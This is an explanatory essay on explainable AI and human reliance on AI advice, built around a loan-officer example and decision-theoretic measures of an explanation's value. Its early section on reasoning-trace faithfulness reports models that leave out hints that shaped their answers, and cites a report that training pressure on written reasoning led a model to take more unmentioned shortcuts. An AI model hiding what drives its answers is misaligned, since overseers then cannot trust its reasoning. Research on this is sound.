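Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving something out does not necessarily make a trace unfaithful. A short text cannot contain everything that happened in a large network, so an omission may only make the trace incomplete. They ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed it. Replacing each failed trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases, the trace had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

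Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90%, which fits the idea that the traces are incomplete. But the models hardly ever mentioned hints given as data tags or as marks beside the suggested answer, however many traces they wrote.

The objection is sound about the word "unfaithful", but it helps the officer less, because the officer sees one trace, not sixteen. If religion influenced the decision, a trace that doesn't mention it leaves out the fact the officer most needed, whether or not we call the trace unfaithful.

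*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to do the task well. A long calculation is one such task. A model can probably say yes or no to a short loan application without writing anything, so its trace is less likely to show what determined its answer.

Training can also make reasoning traces less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to the report, penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning during a small training run raised the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%.

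Checking a trace for logical errors does not settle whether it is faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on school-level maths problems whose steps a program can verify. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of the familiar kinds of problem correctly. They may have done useful reasoning internally that the traces did not record.

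### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin takes all this as a reason to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. A separate explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation as its model instead. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the officer does not know which cases those are. Rudin thinks people cannot trust such explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model behind them either.

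Rudin also argues that explanations often leave out too much. A heat map shows which part of a picture a network used, but not what the network did with it. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for labelling the same photograph a husky and a flute look much the same. A readable model avoids this problem. If the bank used model A, it could print the rule itself, "high income and long credit history", and nobody would need the scores of 0.5.

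One reply is that an explanation need not imitate the whole model. A counterfactual covers only one change to one application, but it can be exactly right about that change, because the program that generates it has run the model on the altered application. Approximate explanations can also be useful to people who can check them. A developer who sees a heat map concentrated on a hospital's logo can cover the logo and test the model again, and loses only an hour if the map was misleading. An applicant who can't check a misleading reason for a refusal may spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing.

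Hullman considers a more radical defence, that even explanations that mean little have some value if they lead people to better decisions, but doubts that anyone would want to build a research programme on such a weak basis. This defence would at least need support from experiments with people, since a measure of faithfulness could not show that decisions improve.

Rudin's argument is persuasive wherever a readable rule predicts about as well as an opaque model. Where no such rule exists, approximate explanations are useful to developers and auditors who can test what they suggest. An officer with ten minutes for each application can rarely do that testing.

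Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't show whether the model's prediction is right. Suppose the bank uses model A and displays its rule. When an applicant with a high income and a short credit history gets a 0, the officer knows exactly why. But the officer has to decide whether this person will repay, and the rule would look the same whether or not similar applicants usually do. Likewise, even if the officer could know that a reasoning trace was faithful, they would still not know whether to follow the advice. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models tended to be less certain of answers that were less faithful to the written reasoning. But it found no consistent link across its datasets and models between faithfulness and whether the answer was correct.

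## Why can a correct explanation leave a decision unchanged?

A loan officer can learn something true about a recommendation and still have no reason to change her decision. Whether she has a reason depends on what the bank gains and loses from its decisions, so it helps to quantify both.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit of profit and a default costs it 4. An applicant who repays with probability *p* then brings in *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 on average, or 5*p* − 4. This is above zero only if *p* is above 80%, so the officer should approve applicants who are more than 80% likely to repay and refuse the others. (A bank that lends at 70%, like the one in the earlier example, acts as if a default cost it 2⅓ times what a repaid loan earns.)

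The software sorts 100 applicants. It recommends approving 80, of whom 72 would repay, and refusing 20, of whom 10 would repay.

| What the officer does | Loans repaid | Defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everyone | 82 | 18 | 82 − 72 = 10 |
| Follows the recommendations | 72 | 8 | 72 − 32 = 40 |

Without the software, the officer would do best to approve everyone, which gives a result of 10. The recommendations raise this to 40. The difference of 30 is the recommendations' *value of information*, which is how much a piece of information raises the expected result for a decision-maker who uses it perfectly.

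### Two explanations of the same recommendations

The bank now adds an explanation to each of the 80 recommendations to approve, naming the feature with the highest attribution score. For 50 applicants that feature is years in the job, and 46 of them repay (92%). For the other 30 it is income, and 26 of them repay (87%). The officer learns something, because she previously had to estimate a 90% chance of repayment for every recommended applicant. But both groups are above 80%, so she still approves all of them. The 50 bring in 46 − 16 = 30 and the 30 bring in 26 − 16 = 10. The total is 40, as before, so the explanation is worth 0.

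This follows from the sure-thing principle in decision theory. If you would do the same thing whatever the answer to a question, you can do it without knowing the answer.

Suppose the software instead shows whether an applicant's income score comes from basic pay or mostly from overtime. Of the 55 applicants whose score comes from basic pay, 54 repay (98%). Of the 25 whose score comes mostly from overtime, only 18 repay (72%). Lending to those 25 brings in 18 − 28 = −10, so the officer should refuse them. The remaining 55 loans bring in 54 − 4 = 50, which is 10 more than lending to all 80, so the overtime explanation is worth 10.

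Both explanations could be faithful to the model, and the officer could get full marks on a comprehension test for either. They differ in value because only the overtime explanation moves some applicants across the 80% line.

The same explanation can also be worth different amounts to different banks. If a default costs a bank 7 instead of 4, its threshold rises to 87.5%, and the 30 applicants whose main feature is income fall just below it. Refusing them raises the bank's result from 16 to 18, so the explanation is worth 2 to this bank, though it was worth nothing to the other.

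The officer can do this arithmetic only if she knows each group's repayment rate. An attribution describes the model, so it does not include the 72% figure. She has to get that from the bank's records or from long experience. Without either, even the overtime explanation may not change her decisions.

### What an ideal decision-maker gains

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general framework. They start from a *decision problem*, which has four parts:

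- the actions a person can choose from (approve or refuse)
- the possible states of the world (the applicant would repay or default)
- a utility function, which scores each action in each state (1 for lending to someone who repays, −4 for lending to someone who defaults, 0 for refusing)
- the probability of each state (82% and 18%).

Whatever the person sees before choosing is a *signal*. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each signal goes together with each state, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average result is the *rational benchmark*. For a signal *V* it is

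R(*V*) = E[ max over actions *a* of E( u(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ) ]

The inner expectation is the average score of an action once she has seen the signal *v*, and the outer one averages over all the signals she might see. The *rational baseline* is the score she gets if she sees no signal and always takes the best single action. The value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline. For the loan recommendations, this is 40 − 10 = 30 per 100 applicants.

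How good an explanation looks depends on the baseline. Advice with the main-feature explanation beats having no software by 30, but all of that gain comes from the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a stricter baseline, the result of always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better.

Proposition 1 of Hullman and colleagues concerns an explanation that a program computes from the case and the model's prediction. SHAP and LIME scores fit this description. If *X* is the applicant's file, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Z* the explanation, the proposition is

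R(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = R(*X*, *Ŷ*)

In other words, an ideal officer who already has the file and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other without any more information about the state of the world. For example, a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" is a garbling of an exact probability. Blackwell showed that an ideal decision-maker never does better with a garbling than with the original in any decision problem.

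Anyone who has the file and the prediction can run the program to produce the explanation, so the officer's screen with the explanation is a garbling of the screen without it. Covering up the explanation gives back the original screen, so each screen is a garbling of the other. Neither can be better than the other, so the two benchmarks are equal. This also holds for methods that estimate their scores from random samples, because the randomness is unrelated to whether the applicant repays.

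The overtime example is consistent with the proposition. The explanation raised the result from 40 to 50 because the officer had been acting on the recommendation alone, and it revealed something she either could not see or was not using. If the payslips are in the file, an ideal officer would have read them, known that applicants who depend on overtime repay only 72% of the time, and refused those 25, reaching 50 without any explanation.

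The same proof applies to the prediction, which a program also computes from the file, so an ideal officer would have no use for the software. The proposition is therefore a poor argument against explanations in particular, and Hullman and colleagues do not use it as one. They conclude that such an explanation can help people only if they use the file imperfectly, and that anyone proposing a new method should specify how they expect people to use it.

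The proposition does not cover explanations that add information from outside the file. If the model uses records the officer can't access, an explanation that mentions one of them gives her new evidence. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman gives the example of displaying the probability that a prediction is correct, and finds it ironic that researchers often don't count this as explainable AI. That probability is the most direct help an officer could get, because her decision depends on it.

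### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues define three separate values because an experiment can have disappointing results for several reasons. Suppose the officers' own judgements sort the 100 applicants exactly as the software does, and the file contains nothing else useful except the difference between basic pay and overtime.

| | What it compares | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
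| *Theoretic value* | An ideal decision-maker with the file, against one who knows only the overall repayment rate | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| *Human-complementary value* | An ideal decision-maker with the officers' judgements and the file, against one with the officers' judgements alone | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| *Behavioral value* | Real officers with the explanation, against real officers without it | Only an experiment can show |

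If real officers with the overtime explanation refused 10 of the 25 risky applicants at random and changed nothing else, they would avoid a loss of 4 on average. The behavioral value would therefore be 4, compared with the 10 available.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a real estate agent who estimates the selling price of homes. Knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points, but by only 9 points if the ideal agent already had a human's price estimate. People's estimates evidently contained much of that information already, so an explanation that helped them use it would add less than one would expect from the first figure.

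The 2026 conference version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* also phrases the three values as questions. Does the task contain useful information that an explanation could help reveal? Does that information go beyond what people already use? And do decisions improve when people get the explanation? A researcher can answer the first two from existing records before recruiting anyone. If either answer is no, a lack of improvement in the experiment would reflect the task and not the explanation. Hullman and colleagues apply the framework to earlier experiments and to a simulated audit of a language model.

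*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) generalizes the human-complementary value to measure what any signal adds to the decisions of any agent, whether a person, an AI system or a team of both. For example, it can measure what an AI's predictions add to a doctor's decisions, or what the doctor adds to the AI's decisions.

The theoretic value does not depend on what the explanation contains. An attribution that highlights the right entries and one that highlights random entries have the same theoretic value, because both come with the same file. The theoretic value therefore measures how much room for improvement the task offers. It is hard to calculate for images and text, where every case is different. If each X-ray occurs only once in the records, an ideal decision-maker who has learned from those records will appear to know every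 answer. Hullman and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases before calculating the benchmark.

The theoretic value of information can never be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the behavioral value can be negative because information may mislead people. The behavioral value can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who approves everyone.

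### Where people fall short of the ideal

An ideal officer reads everything, remembers how similar applicants turned out, and always picks the better option. Real officers can fail at each of these, and Hullman and colleagues describe how an explanation might then help.

A *misinformed* agent gets a blurred version of the file. She may have skimmed it, or have a rough idea of what its entries imply. An attribution that puts most of the weight on overtime can then bring her closer to what a careful reader would have concluded. A *misoptimizing* agent has accurate beliefs but does not always choose the best action, perhaps because she is in a hurry. By checking whether the highlighted features are ones she would have relied on, she can estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and give it more or less weight accordingly. Both mechanisms require her to have some knowledge of lending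 already. An *uninformed* agent, who has no idea how income or overtime relates to repayment or how often the model is right, has nothing to compare the explanation with. She needs to see something like the probability that the advice is correct. (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld take a stricter view and argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer.)

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study limited attention using an algorithm that makes no prediction and only picks a few facts about each case for a person to look at. They tested it with simulated readers on data about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the readers' losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Losses were also lower than when the readers saw all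 43 facts other than the price.

Seeing more facts can't make an ideal reader's decisions worse, but Guo and Spiess also model a *naive* reader, who takes each fact at face value and ignores why the algorithm selected it. Suppose a loan applicant missed a payment while in hospital. A naive officer who sees the missed payment but not the hospital stay will be too pessimistic, so if the software can show only one of the two facts, it might be better to show neither. A *sophisticated* officer also considers what the software leaves out. If it highlights an applicant's savings and not the payment record, she infers that the payment record is unremarkable. Guo and Spiess show that highlights designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Their highlights describe the case rather than a model, but a feature attribution directs attention in much the same way, so its effect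 should also depend on the kind of reader.

It is harder to give people knowledge of the model's errors. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish between understanding the task, the model, and the model's errors. In the loan example, these mean knowing which applicants would repay, which ones the model would approve, and where the two differ. They prove that explanations can improve a person's understanding of the model, but not of the task or the model's errors, unless we assume that the person already has some intuitions about the task, such as what kind of applicant tends to repay.

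Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the predictions and explanations. Removing participants' intuitions about the task made them agree with the predictions more often. Participants also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. Chen and colleagues note that these results don't directly test their theorems, but they fit the idea that people judge an explanation by what they already believe. This helps only as far as those beliefs are right. An officer with a mistaken prejudice against applicants who work overtime would be convinced by an explanation that reflects the same prejudice.

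People can also combine two sound opinions badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model that separates what the AI adds to a person's knowledge from the person's imperfect way of combining the two. One possible mistake is to treat overlapping evidence as independent. If the officer is worried about a missed payment and the software recommends refusal, she may count the recommendation as a second reason to refuse, even though it is based on the same missed payment. Research by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. An explanation that names the missed payment as the main reason for the software's recommendation could in principle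 correct the officer's double counting, but it would not raise her estimate of how good the software is.

### Missed facts and different judgements

How much an explanation can change the officer's mind also depends on why she and the software disagree. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of disagreement in *Attribution and Persuasion*. In an *attention difference*, the AI has used a fact that the person overlooked. In a *comprehension difference*, both have the same facts but weigh them differently. In their mathematical model, pointing out an overlooked fact always persuades the person, but revealing a different weighting does so only if the person's judgement is sufficiently worse than the AI's.

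Suppose the officer wants to approve an applicant but the software recommends refusal. If the explanation reveals a second loan that she had missed, her estimate drops to 60% and she refuses. If it reveals only that the model gives a gap in employment more weight than she does, her estimate might drop only to 84%, and she would still approve. She understands the explanation in both cases, but in the second she learns where she and the model differ and keeps her own view.

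Li and colleagues conclude from this that an AI can be more persuasive if it gives no reasons. Without an explanation, the officer has to guess why the software disagrees with her. If she thinks that a missed fact and a different weighting are equally likely, her estimate is the average of 60% and 84%, which is 72%, so she follows the software and refuses every time, even when she missed nothing.

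Persuading people more often does not necessarily improve their decisions. By her own reckoning, the officer should approve the 84% applicant, but she can't tell which applicant that is without the explanation. In Li and colleagues' model, hiding the reasons improves accuracy when people worry about their reputation. Skilled officers overrule the software on matters of judgement, so less skilled officers do the same to look skilled. When the reasons are hidden, skilled officers follow the software more often, so following it no longer suggests a lack of skill. Hiding the reasons can also make people more willing to look for further evidence. These results assume that people reason perfectly from what they see, and they would need testing in a real bank. But they do show that an officer may disregard a good explanation because agreeing with it could make her look less skilled.

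### When the officer knows something the model doesn't

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* points out that experts often draw on information that the algorithm's training data does not contain, a situation Proposition 1 leaves out. For example, the officer may know that an applicant has just signed a contract for a better job. To use this well, she has to know whether the model's prediction already reflects it.

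Suppose the model's estimate is 75% and the new job should add 10 points. The officer's own overall estimate, with the job included, is 80%. If she doesn't know what the model is based on, she may split the difference, arrive at 77.5% and refuse. A list of the model's inputs would show her that the job is not among them, so she could add the 10 points to the model's 75% and approve at 85%. If the job were on the list, adding 10 points would count it twice, and she should stay at 75%.

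*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. This reduced the error by 34%.

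This is direct evidence that information about a model can improve decisions, even when it is only a list of inputs, with no scores or reasons. The participants had something useful to add, and they could see from the list where to add it.

### Other reasons a decision stays the same

An explanation often confirms the decision. If the advice is right and the reasons are good, someone who already planned to follow it should still do so. This will happen more often the more accurate the model is, so a low rate of changed decisions is not evidence that the explanations are bad.

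An explanation can also answer a different question from the one the decision depends on. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) measures the goodness of an explanation by how much it improves the listener's expected result. That improvement may be zero or negative. In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour asks why because he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the fire needed only the thatch, only the drought, either one, or both together. In fact it needed both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out exactly one possibility, but only the first bears on whether he should replace his roof.

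The calculations here go beyond Harding and colleagues' discussion of this example. Replacing the roof scores 0. Keeping it scores −1 if thatch plays a part in fires, as it does in three of the four possibilities, and 1 if it doesn't. Keeping it therefore scores −0.5 on average, and a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof without asking anyone. If he takes the answer at face value, he still replaces it whichever answer he gets, so both explanations are worth 0 to him. The explanations have different effects if Bob is less than perfectly rational and chooses the better option more often the bigger its advantage. With the rationality parameter in their formula set to 1, he replaces the roof with a probability of 62% if he hears nothing, 73% if he hears about the thatch and 58% if he hears about the drought. The statement about the drought therefore makes him slightly less likely to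 choose the better option, even though it is true.

Sometimes the person has no way to act on what they learn. A loan officer who can't override the software can only report the overtime explanation. A limit on lending can also leave the decision unchanged. If the bank has money for only 40 loans, the officer should pick the 40 best applicants, and an explanation that raises her estimate for every applicant equally doesn't change which 40 are best.

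Two discoveries can also cancel each other out. The officer may find that the missed payment belonged to someone else and that the applicant's income is lower than stated, and end up with the same estimate as before.

### "Need not", "never" and "should not"

The main-feature explanation shows that a correct explanation can leave a decision unchanged, and the overtime explanation shows that one can also change it. People can also be wrong about whether a decision should change, either by changing it when they shouldn't or by keeping it when they should. For example, an officer may understand from a correct explanation that 30 of the recommended applicants repay less often than the other 50, and feel that she ought to do something about it. If she refuses those 30, the result falls from 40 to 30, because their 87% repayment rate still made them worth lending to.

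For the same reason, decisions can change while the result stays the same. Suppose the overtime explanation makes the officer more suspicious in general. She refuses all 25 applicants who depend on overtime, which gains 10, and also 11 of the other 55 at random, which loses 10 on average. Her total is back at 40, but she has changed 36 decisions. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

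These calculations all take the bank's goal as given. A reader of Hullman's blog post objected that an explanation can give people a reason to reject that goal. As a loan officer, the reader might approve an applicant whom the AI had rejected if the explanation was that being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. Measured by repayments, that decision might count as a mistake caused by the explanation, but the officer would call it refusing to pass on someone else's discrimination. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrongly specified. Hullman and colleagues make a similar concession about choices for which past data is a poor guide, such as which unusual start-up to invest in. Nobody can calculate the benchmark for these choices with any confidence, so a value of 0 would not be a good reason to withhold an explanation.

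## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Researchers who test an explanation usually know what the AI advised in each case, whether the advice was right and what the participant decided. Many also ask participants how much they trust the system. The same experiment can look like a success or a failure depending on which of these records the researchers use and how they combine them.

In the following invented experiment, people answer yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI, and explanations make them follow more of it.

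| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people follow | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong advice that people follow | 50% | 60% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 60% |

*Discernment* is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. It stays at 20 percentage points, so the explanations have made people more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people follow 70% of the right advice and reject 50% of the wrong advice, which gives 56 + 10 = 66 right decisions. With explanations, they follow 80% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice, which gives 64 + 8 = 72. Accuracy therefore rises from 66% to 72% through compliance alone.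 If the AI is right only half the time, the same increase in compliance does not change accuracy.

A bank might welcome 6 more correct decisions in every 100, but it could get them without explanations by telling its officers to follow the software more often. If they always followed it, they would be right in 80 cases out of 100.

### Agreement, accuracy and trust

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy. As the table shows, accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, and experimenters often set that rate by choosing the cases.

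Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI. In the invented experiment, agreement rises from 66% to 76% with the better AI and from 60% to 70% with the worse one. The increase is the same whether or not decisions improve. Agreement also includes cases in which people would have decided the same way without advice.

Stated trust is an even less direct measure of appropriate reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged which university students were in danger of dropping out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong in 4 of the 15 cases. The correlation between participants' trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so the ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

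*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate discernment from compliance. One number measures discernment, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong. Another, the *response bias*, measures their tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. It is negative if they lean towards accepting. For the invented experiment, the standard formulas give a discernment of 0.52 without explanations and 0.59 with them, while the bias goes from −0.26 to −0.55. By this method, people become slightly more discerning, but most of the change is still compliance.

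### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

In a *one-step* design, participants see the case and the advice together and decide once. In a *two-step* design, they decide alone, then see the advice and decide again.

A one-step experiment is enough to fill in the table above. Researchers can assign people at random to advice with or without explanations and compare how much right and wrong advice each group follows, but they can't tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. A two-step experiment can measure this through the *switch rate*, which is how often people change their decision when the AI disagrees with it. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment agreed with the AI 73% of the time, but those in the two-step groups switched in only 35% of the cases where it contradicted them. Much of the agreement came from people whose initial decisions already matched the AI's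 advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 experiments used a design with two or more steps.

The initial answer is especially useful when people estimate a number. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked people to guess how many jellybeans were in a jar that held 856. If someone guesses 400 and a language model suggests 600, the advice is wrong but would still improve the guess. Researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is the fraction of the distance from the initial guess to the advice that the person moves. Someone who goes from 400 to 500 has a weight of 0.5.

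Two-step designs have a drawback, which is that making people commit to an answer may change how they treat the advice. Bo and colleagues chose this design partly because online workers have little stake in the task, and might follow the AI unusually often if they saw its answer straight away. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. Deciding first raised the odds that participants accepted wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Their participants received a flat fee and only had to imagine the consequences, so the result may not carry over to people with something at stake. (In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people did better on brain teasers if they tried them before consulting ChatGPT.)

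The study design can reverse the apparent effect of explanations on trust. In Spillner and colleagues' two-step groups, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step groups, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance only where the person's first decision and the advice conflict. They define two ratios:

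- *Relative AI reliance* = CAIR ÷ CA. CA is the number of cases in which the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, and CAIR is the number of those in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* = CSR ÷ IA. IA is the number of cases in which the person is right at first and the advice is wrong, and CSR is the number of those in which the person keeps the right answer.

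They call the pair of ratios the *Appropriateness of Reliance*. Both would be 1 for someone who always made the right choice between their own decision and the AI's. Here is how a loan officer might score on 100 applications:

| Officer's first decision | Software's advice | Applications | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | All 50 right |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 12, which are right |
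| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her decision in 7, which are right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | All 10 wrong |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%, and her relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10 = 70%. She followed 13 of the software's 20 wrong recommendations, but 10 of those matched her first decision, and she gave up a right decision only 3 times. If we ignored her first decisions, she would seem to over-rely heavily on the software. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference between the 3 cases and the other 10 also matters ethically, since in those 10 she was not competent to get the answer right by herself.

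Researchers disagree on how to classify the last row. Raees and Papangelis found 10 experiments that would count it as over-reliance and 10 that leave it out, following Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use Federico Cabitza and colleagues' scheme for describing technology's influence on people, which classifies such cases as "detrimental reliance".

Schemmer and colleagues used their measure in a two-step experiment with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's prediction, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it classified half of them correctly.

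| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was just statistically significant (p = 0.05), while the small fall in relative self-reliance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The change in accuracy from before to after the advice was also significantly better with highlights. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people comply, because compliance alone would also have significantly lowered relative self-reliance.

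The numbers only partly support this. A relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that when people were right at first and the advice was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 28.1% of the time. So without highlights, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, barely distinguishing between the two. With highlights, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, so discernment seems to have improved, with the gap growing from 1.5 points to 8.4. But the experiment was too small to rule out a fall in relative self-reliance of about 10 points, which would be as large as the gain in relative AI reliance. The highlights may therefore have only made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

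Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate overall when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which is known as *human-AI synergy*. Their participants did not achieve it, with or without highlights.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can make sensible behaviour look like a mistake. An officer who follows all of the software's advice is counted as over-relying on it whenever it is wrong, even if nobody could have known it was wrong at the time. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and contrast it with *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better when the decision was made.

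Guo, Wu and colleagues turn the second idea into a measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations. People over-rely if they are above this level and under-rely if they are below it.

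The officer in the last example disagreed with the software 40 times. Suppose that 30 of those applicants had salaried jobs, and the software was right about 27 of them. The other 10 were self-employed, and the software was right about only 3. The ideal decision-maker would follow the software for the salaried applicants and the officer for the self-employed ones, and get 27 + 7 = 34 of the 40 right. Adding the 50 cases in which both were right from the start gives 84 correct decisions.

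The officer got 69 right. She followed the software in 15 of the 40 disagreements, whereas the ideal decision-maker followed it in 30. To measure how many correct decisions she lost by following it less often, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who is also limited to following it 15 times but chooses the best 15 cases. Those cases would all be salaried applicants, and this decision-maker would get 72 right on average.

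| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 60 |
| Officer with the software (*B*) | 69 |
| Ideal decision-maker limited to the officer's reliance level (*Rᵐ*) | 72 |
| Software alone (*R₀*, the better of the officer and the software) | 80 |
| Ideal decision-maker (*R*) | 84 |

Of the 15 right decisions the officer missed, 12 are *reliance loss* (*R* − *Rᵐ*), which comes from following the software too rarely. The other 3 are *discrimination loss* (*Rᵐ* − *B*), which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R₀*, here 4, which is the most that combining the officer and the software could add to the better of them alone. This gives losses of 3 and 0.75, which researchers can compare across experiments with different scoring.

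This bank should start by showing the officer how accurate the software is. An explanation that helped her choose better when to follow the software, without making her follow it more often, could add at most 3 right decisions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found results that the original measures had not shown. In one by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have done barely better than the AI alone, so people could hardly have outperformed it, however good the explanations were. Participants shown the AI's accuracy had less discrimination loss than those shown heat maps, and about the same reliance loss.

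The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

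In the third, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice immediately. A change in procedure can therefore correct how often people follow advice without helping them recognise when they should.

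The framework assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't yet cover estimates that fall in between. It also requires a record or a good estimate of what people would have decided without the AI.

### Ratings and substitute tasks

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people which explanation they prefer, or by asking them to predict the AI's output, which is called forward simulation. Neither method measures people's decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the results of such evaluations match those of real decision tasks.

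The participants looked at photographs of meals. One group predicted whether a simulated AI would classify the fat content as above a certain percentage. Another group judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. Both groups saw two forms of explanation in turn: photographs of similar meals and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

In the prediction task, 62% of participants preferred to work with the AI that showed similar meals, although they predicted the AI's output equally well with either explanation. In the decision task, 63% instead chose the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet people caught fewer of its mistakes. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% with similar meals. When it was right, they did so 81% and 78% of the time. Discernment was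 therefore about 29 points with ingredient lists and 41 points with similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They think mental effort explains this. People who have to predict an AI's output must study its explanations, but people who have to make a decision can skip them and accept the advice. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. In the decision task, people may have taken the lists as a sign of the AI's competence without checking them. Eleven further participants made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and most of them preferred the similar meals, as participants in the prediction task had. Asking people to think aloud apparently can make them pay more attention to explanations.

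A developer who had relied on ratings from the decision task would have picked the explanation that left more errors uncaught. Ratings still have some use, since an officer who dislikes a tool may stop using it.

### What participants need to know

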